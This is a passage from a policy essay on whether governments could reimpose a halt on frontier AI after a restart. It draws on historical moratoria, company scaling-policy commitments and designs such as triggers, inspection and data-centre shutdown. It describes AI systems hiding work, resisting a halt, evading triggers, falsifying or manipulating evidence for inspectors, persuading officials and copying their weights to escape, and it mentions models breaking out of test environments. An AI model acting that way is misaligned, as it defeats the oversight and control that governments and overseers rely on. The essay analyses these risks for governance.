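Even good assessors will sometimes approve a step that turns out to be dangerous, so a restart is safer if governments can stop development again. A second halt could be harder than the first, even though governments would already have done it once.

### What changes after a restart

Suppose governments let the AI company from the earlier examples restart, and two years later its staff find that the research system has been hiding some of its work. The system is more capable than anything that existed during the pause, so it may be better at resisting a halt. More companies and countries can now build one like it. The inspectors who enforced the pause have found other jobs, and customers, investors and armed forces now depend on the new models.

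Governments could prevent some of this. They can keep the inspectors by continuing to pay them, and limit dependence by requiring important services to keep an older model ready for use. Guarding model weights and tracking chips would slow the spread to other developers, though nobody can withdraw a published method. Growth in capability is the purpose of restarting, so governments can't prevent it and can only make each increase smaller.

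A second halt would be easier in one respect, because governments would already have found the chips, trained the inspectors and agreed on rules. If they kept these arrangements in place, they could stop again much faster.

The value of being able to pause again depends on how often warning signs come before a disaster and how often governments act on them in time. Suppose the restart takes ten steps, each with a 2 percent chance of loss of control, for a total risk of about 18 percent, and that half of these disasters would give some warning. If governments stopped in time and fixed the problem after four out of five warnings, the total would fall to about 11 percent, but if they did so after only one in five, it would still be about 17 percent.

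No government has yet halted and restarted AI development, but people have stopped other dangerous work, resumed it, and sometimes tried to stop again.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus can turn human cells cancerous in the laboratory, and microbiologists urged him not to do the experiment. He called it off in early 1972. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) describes how the worry spread as new enzymes made it much easier to join DNA from different species. In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind added genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to self-copying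 DNA, and the other joined self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses.

The letter had no legal force, and biologists had never tried such a moratorium. But the researchers depended on a few funders and suppliers, who supported the moratorium. Britain's Medical Research Council effectively banned the experiments. One company shipped its enzymes with a notice that buyers should not use them for the work Berg's group wanted to avoid.

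The pause was meant to last until scientists understood the risks better and had written guidelines. In February 1975, 153 people met for this purpose at Asilomar in California. Peterson writes that some were reluctant to call any experiment hazardous because they feared the moratorium would become a permanent ban. Berg later recalled that the debate shifted when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting safety rules to match. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, proposed breeding bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

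The participants therefore lifted the pause only in part. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) allowed most of the work to go ahead under four levels of containment, ranging from lab coats and no eating at the bench to air locks and a shower on the way out. The most dangerous experiments stayed on hold, including any with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The organisers wanted the rules to be strictest at the start, and expected to revise their risk levels "upward or downward" as they learned more.

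The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research, then wrote guidelines that laboratories had to follow to keep their grants. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, report that companies without NIH money also complied, and that the NIH has since relaxed the rules in some areas and added to them in others. They think the early fears were greatly overstated. The NIH could have restored restraint fairly easily by raising the containment level for an experiment or withholding a grant. But no disaster ever forced it to reimpose a general halt, so this power is largely untested.

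Conditions were also much more favourable than they would be for AI. Recombinant DNA had no practical applications yet, so biologists lost little by waiting several months. They could also weaken their bacteria until an escaped one would probably die. An AI company could tie a model to its own chips, but a thief or a capable enough system might undo that. Even among biologists, not everyone follows a voluntary norm. After scientists had called for a similar halt to editing the genes of human embryos, He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had done it and that twins had been born.

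### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

Fear of radioactive fallout led to the first halt in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when negotiations were to begin. He would renew the suspension each year if the talks made progress on inspection. Britain joined, and the Soviet Union tested twice in early November and then stopped for nearly three years.

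No treaty bound any of the countries observing the nuclear test moratorium. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing and promised only to announce it in advance. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

At the end of August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing. It exploded a bomb on 1 September and more than 50 others in just over two months, including the largest ever, at about 50 megatons. Nobody can organise a series like that in a few days, so the preparations must have begun well before the announcement. The United States carried out an underground test two weeks after the first Soviet one, but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that Americans now knew enough "never to offer again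 an uninspected moratorium".

The three governments did limit testing again, but it took them 23 months and a new treaty. They signed it in August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, and it banned tests everywhere except underground. They exempted underground tests largely because they could not agree on inspections for them, while most other tests could be detected from a distance. American military chiefs supported the treaty on conditions that included staying ready to resume atmospheric tests. Readiness to test had made the first halt easy to break, but it also gave each side a way to respond if the other broke the treaty.

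The comparison between nuclear testing and AI is weakest on visibility and time. Other countries can detect a large bomb test from the shaking ground and radioactive dust, but they may find no sign of a training run in an unknown building. The world survived two years of renewed nuclear testing, but if companies resumed work on superintelligence for two years, they might take a step that nobody could reverse.

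### Dangerous viruses, 2014 to 2025

Gain-of-function research gives viruses or other microbes new abilities. In 2011 two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which worried many scientists because ferrets catch flu much as people do. In 2014 American government laboratories had a series of accidents, one of which may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax. That October the White House stopped funding new studies likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air. It asked scientists already funded for such work to pause voluntarily.

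This pause was to end when the government, after advice from outside experts, adopted a policy for such research. Nobody had to show that the work had become safe. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, and a committee began to review risky proposals before they received funding. The committee considered only a handful of projects, and critics complained that it worked in secret.

New restrictions came more than seven years later, after the covid-19 pandemic and a bitter dispute over whether it had begun in a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and to suspend it in the United States until officials had written a new policy. They missed his 120-day deadline. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years.

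Trump could act without a new law or anyone else's agreement because the government controlled the grants. But a later president could use the same power to lift the restrictions just as quickly, and it mainly affects scientists who want federal money. Stopping grants would hardly slow the leading AI companies, which raise their money from investors and customers. Restricting their supply of chips would be the nearest equivalent. The timing is also worrying, because the political will to restore restraint came only after a pandemic had killed millions of people, even though nobody had established that research caused it.

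### Sanctions on Iran, 2025

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Diplomats knew that Russia or China could veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back, so they designed a process that a veto couldn't block. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, any country in the deal could complain that another had seriously broken it. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. The power to use this mechanism, which became known as snapback, was due to expire in October 2025.

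The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. In 2020 the United States tried to use snapback, but most of the Council held that it had lost that right by leaving. Britain, France and Germany did not trigger snapback until 28 August 2025. By then Iran had enriched more than 400 kilograms of uranium to 60 percent, not far from weapons grade, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise them.

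The mechanism worked as intended, since nobody could veto the return of sanctions. But it restored only the sanctions. Iran did not go back to the 2015 limits, its enriched uranium still existed, and inspectors no longer knew exactly where it was. The mechanism also wasn't fully automatic, because a government first had to decide to complain, and for six years no government with an undisputed right to complain did so.

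A mechanism for reimposing a pause on AI would need to act much faster than sanctions, which put pressure on a government over years. A developer close to superintelligence might finish building it before sanctions had much effect. Inspectors can also weigh uranium, and engineers can dilute it, but neither can be sure of finding every copy of a model.

### What made restraint easier to restore?

| Halt | Could people recover from the harm? | Could outsiders see a violation? | What continued during the halt? | How could restraint return? |
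|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Unknown at the time | Partly, through grants and publications | Work on safer bacteria | Funders could tighten their guidelines |
| Nuclear tests | Mostly, after any one test | Yes, except for small underground tests | Preparations for new tests | By a new agreement |
| Gain-of-function research | Only at great cost, after a pandemic | Mainly in federally funded work | Exempted projects and work on policy | By presidential order |
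| Limits on Iran | Only partly, since the knowledge remained | Yes, until inspectors lost access | Some research on centrifuges | Sanctions returned automatically after a complaint, but the limits did not |

What people did during each halt seems to matter as much as the rules for ending it. The biologists worked on making later experiments safer, while the Soviet Union prepared for a long series of tests. AI companies could do both kinds of work during a pause. Those that kept selling their existing models would still have their chips and engineers, so they could do safety research, but they could also resume training within days.

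The faster a company can resume, the more closely inspectors therefore have to watch it. Inspectors who visit twice a year may notice in time if a company needs months to resume, but they have to be on site already if it needs only days.

An automatic return prevents one country from blocking a response, but someone still has to notice the violation, be willing to act and have a way to stop the work. The technology in all four cases was also passive, whereas a capable AI system might try to persuade officials that the halt was unnecessary.

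### The six-month pause that never began

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company a few months later. No leading company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

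The 2023 letter offers little evidence on whether governments could restore a halt, because no halt followed it. Most of its signatories were asking other people to stop, and those people had investors who wanted them to continue. In 1974, by contrast, Berg and his colleagues offered to stop their own experiments, and funders then backed them up.

### What became of companies' promises to stop

Some companies made their own promises. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set danger levels in advance and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures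 to keep the risk acceptable.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Biological risk is an example of the ambiguity. The company's models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

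Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, replaces the old promise with commitments that depend on competitors. They apply to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or one that coincides with AI dramatically speeding up progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
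| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay in the most worrying situation, a close race against at least one careless rival. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but it does not promise one. Even the first commitment can lapse because a rival catches up, even if the model is no safer than before.

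The company justifies the change by arguing that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument is reasonable and applies to any promise by a single company. But a promise that lapses when competition gets fierce cannot serve as a halt, because that is when a halt is needed most. OpenAI had already made a similar allowance in the framework it revised in April 2025, under which it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

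Some observers felt misled. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself bound so that he could not give in to the Sirens.

Anthropic has also had trouble defining the acceleration that would count as dangerous. Its threshold is a doubled rate of progress, meaning as much progress in one year as it would otherwise expect in two. If computing power and better methods normally give a ninefold gain each year, a doubled rate would give 9 × 9, or 81-fold. In July the company added that a steady overall rate would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. The evaluator METR has since examined the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as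 fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI itself, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This estimate is close to the threshold but measures something different, so people could easily disagree about whether the company has crossed it.

The policy did some good. Anthropic says it pushed the company to build better defences against biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company has also put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment work. It may extend the delay if safety progress is not good enough by January. Anthropic's share price rose by about 16 percent on the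 day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have been alarmed.

These delays show that a leading company can tolerate a wait of weeks. But Anthropic alone decides when they start and end, and nobody can require it to stop again.

### Designs for stopping again

Four designs would help governments keep the ability to reinstate a pause without relying on promises alone. But each would stop working at some level of AI capability, in most cases well before superintelligence.

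| Design | Level at which it would probably stop working |
|---|---|
| Agreed triggers | AI that can recognise what would set off a trigger and avoid it |
| Release in small steps | AI that can improve itself substantially between one permission and the next |
| Standing inspection | AI that can falsify the inspectors' evidence, or dangerous models that run on too few chips to track |
| Power to shut down data centres | AI that can keep copies of itself running elsewhere |

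If governments agree in advance on what would trigger a new pause, they don't have to negotiate during an emergency. The best triggers are events that both sides can see, such as a company turning inspectors away, a model running outside its approved network, or somebody disabling a monitor. Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that an estimate of risk is a much worse trigger.

Whether a pause can be put back also depends on the voting rule. Suppose the United States and China review development every three months, each judging independently. If there is a real danger, each has an 80 percent chance of wanting a halt, and if there is none, each has a 10 percent chance. If both must agree to stop, they will stop for 64 percent of real dangers. If either can impose a halt, as under snapback, they will stop for 96 percent, but they will also stop in 19 percent of safe quarters, or about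 once every 16 months. Governments would soon be tempted to abolish a rule that caused so many false alarms. They could make the rule less disruptive by keeping the first halt short and limiting how often each country may call one.

Permission to train could also expire automatically. If a company's licence lasted 90 days, regulators would have to renew it for development to continue, so a deadlock among them would stop the work. Engineers could build the same rule into chips that need a new code every few weeks to keep working. This would restore the restraint itself, which snapback failed to do with Iran. The chip restriction would fail if the system or its owners learned to forge the codes.

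Within one country, a permanent agency could decide when to stop. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested giving this power to a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. He is open to limiting the computing power that companies use for research, but would rather the agency block new models until their safeguards catch up, because this rewards companies for making safer technology. The incentive is sensible, but it depends on the agency being able to tell whether a safeguard works.

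Triggers may be the first of the four designs to fail, because a system might learn to avoid setting them off long before it could resist being switched off.

Releasing new systems in small steps makes a halt less disruptive, provided the previous model stays in service. Governments could then tell companies to go back one version, and hospitals and banks would lose some performance but keep running. Going back would be much harder once the new model had trained other models or written software that everyone used. This approach would fail if an AI doing its own research could improve greatly within days, without a new training run that needed permission. Regulators would then be approving one system while the company was already running a much better one.

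Under standing inspection, inspectors stay after the pause ends. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues give inspectors continuous physical access to chips at first, and hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips can later replace much of this access. They also warn that if governments wait too long, the spread of hardware and rapid feedback loops in AI research could make reliable verification impossible. A restart could produce both, so governments should treat the loss of inspectors' access, or of their ability to find most chips, as a reason to halt even if no model has misbehaved.

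Inspection could also strengthen the companies' own promises. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals applies only if the company has strong evidence that they are careful, and inspectors could supply it. But Anthropic expects that once AI can automate AI research, it may produce much of the analysis people use to judge its safety, and may be able to manipulate that evidence. Inspectors would then need measurements that no AI can alter, such as a building's electricity use, but these reveal little about what a model is doing.

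The power to shut down data centres is the last resort. It requires legal authority that officials can use within hours, switches that no software controls, and regular drills. It also requires keeping older systems in separate buildings, because a government may hesitate to shut down a data centre that runs its hospitals. A drill that disrupts nothing important would be good evidence that the government could use this power.

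This power already has little effect on a model whose weights anyone can download. For a closed model, it would last until the system could copy its weights to outside computers, pay for or steal enough computing power, and stay hidden. Breaking out of a test environment, as several companies' models did in 2026, is easier than maintaining a complete, hidden copy elsewhere. But a system far less capable than a superintelligence might be able to hide a copy, so governments could lose their last resort several steps before AI reaches that level.

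Regulators should therefore treat their power to reimpose the pause as a reason to allow the early steps of a restart, if recent drills show that this power works. Before any step that might produce a system able to survive outside its data centre, they should assume they cannot reverse a decision to go ahead.
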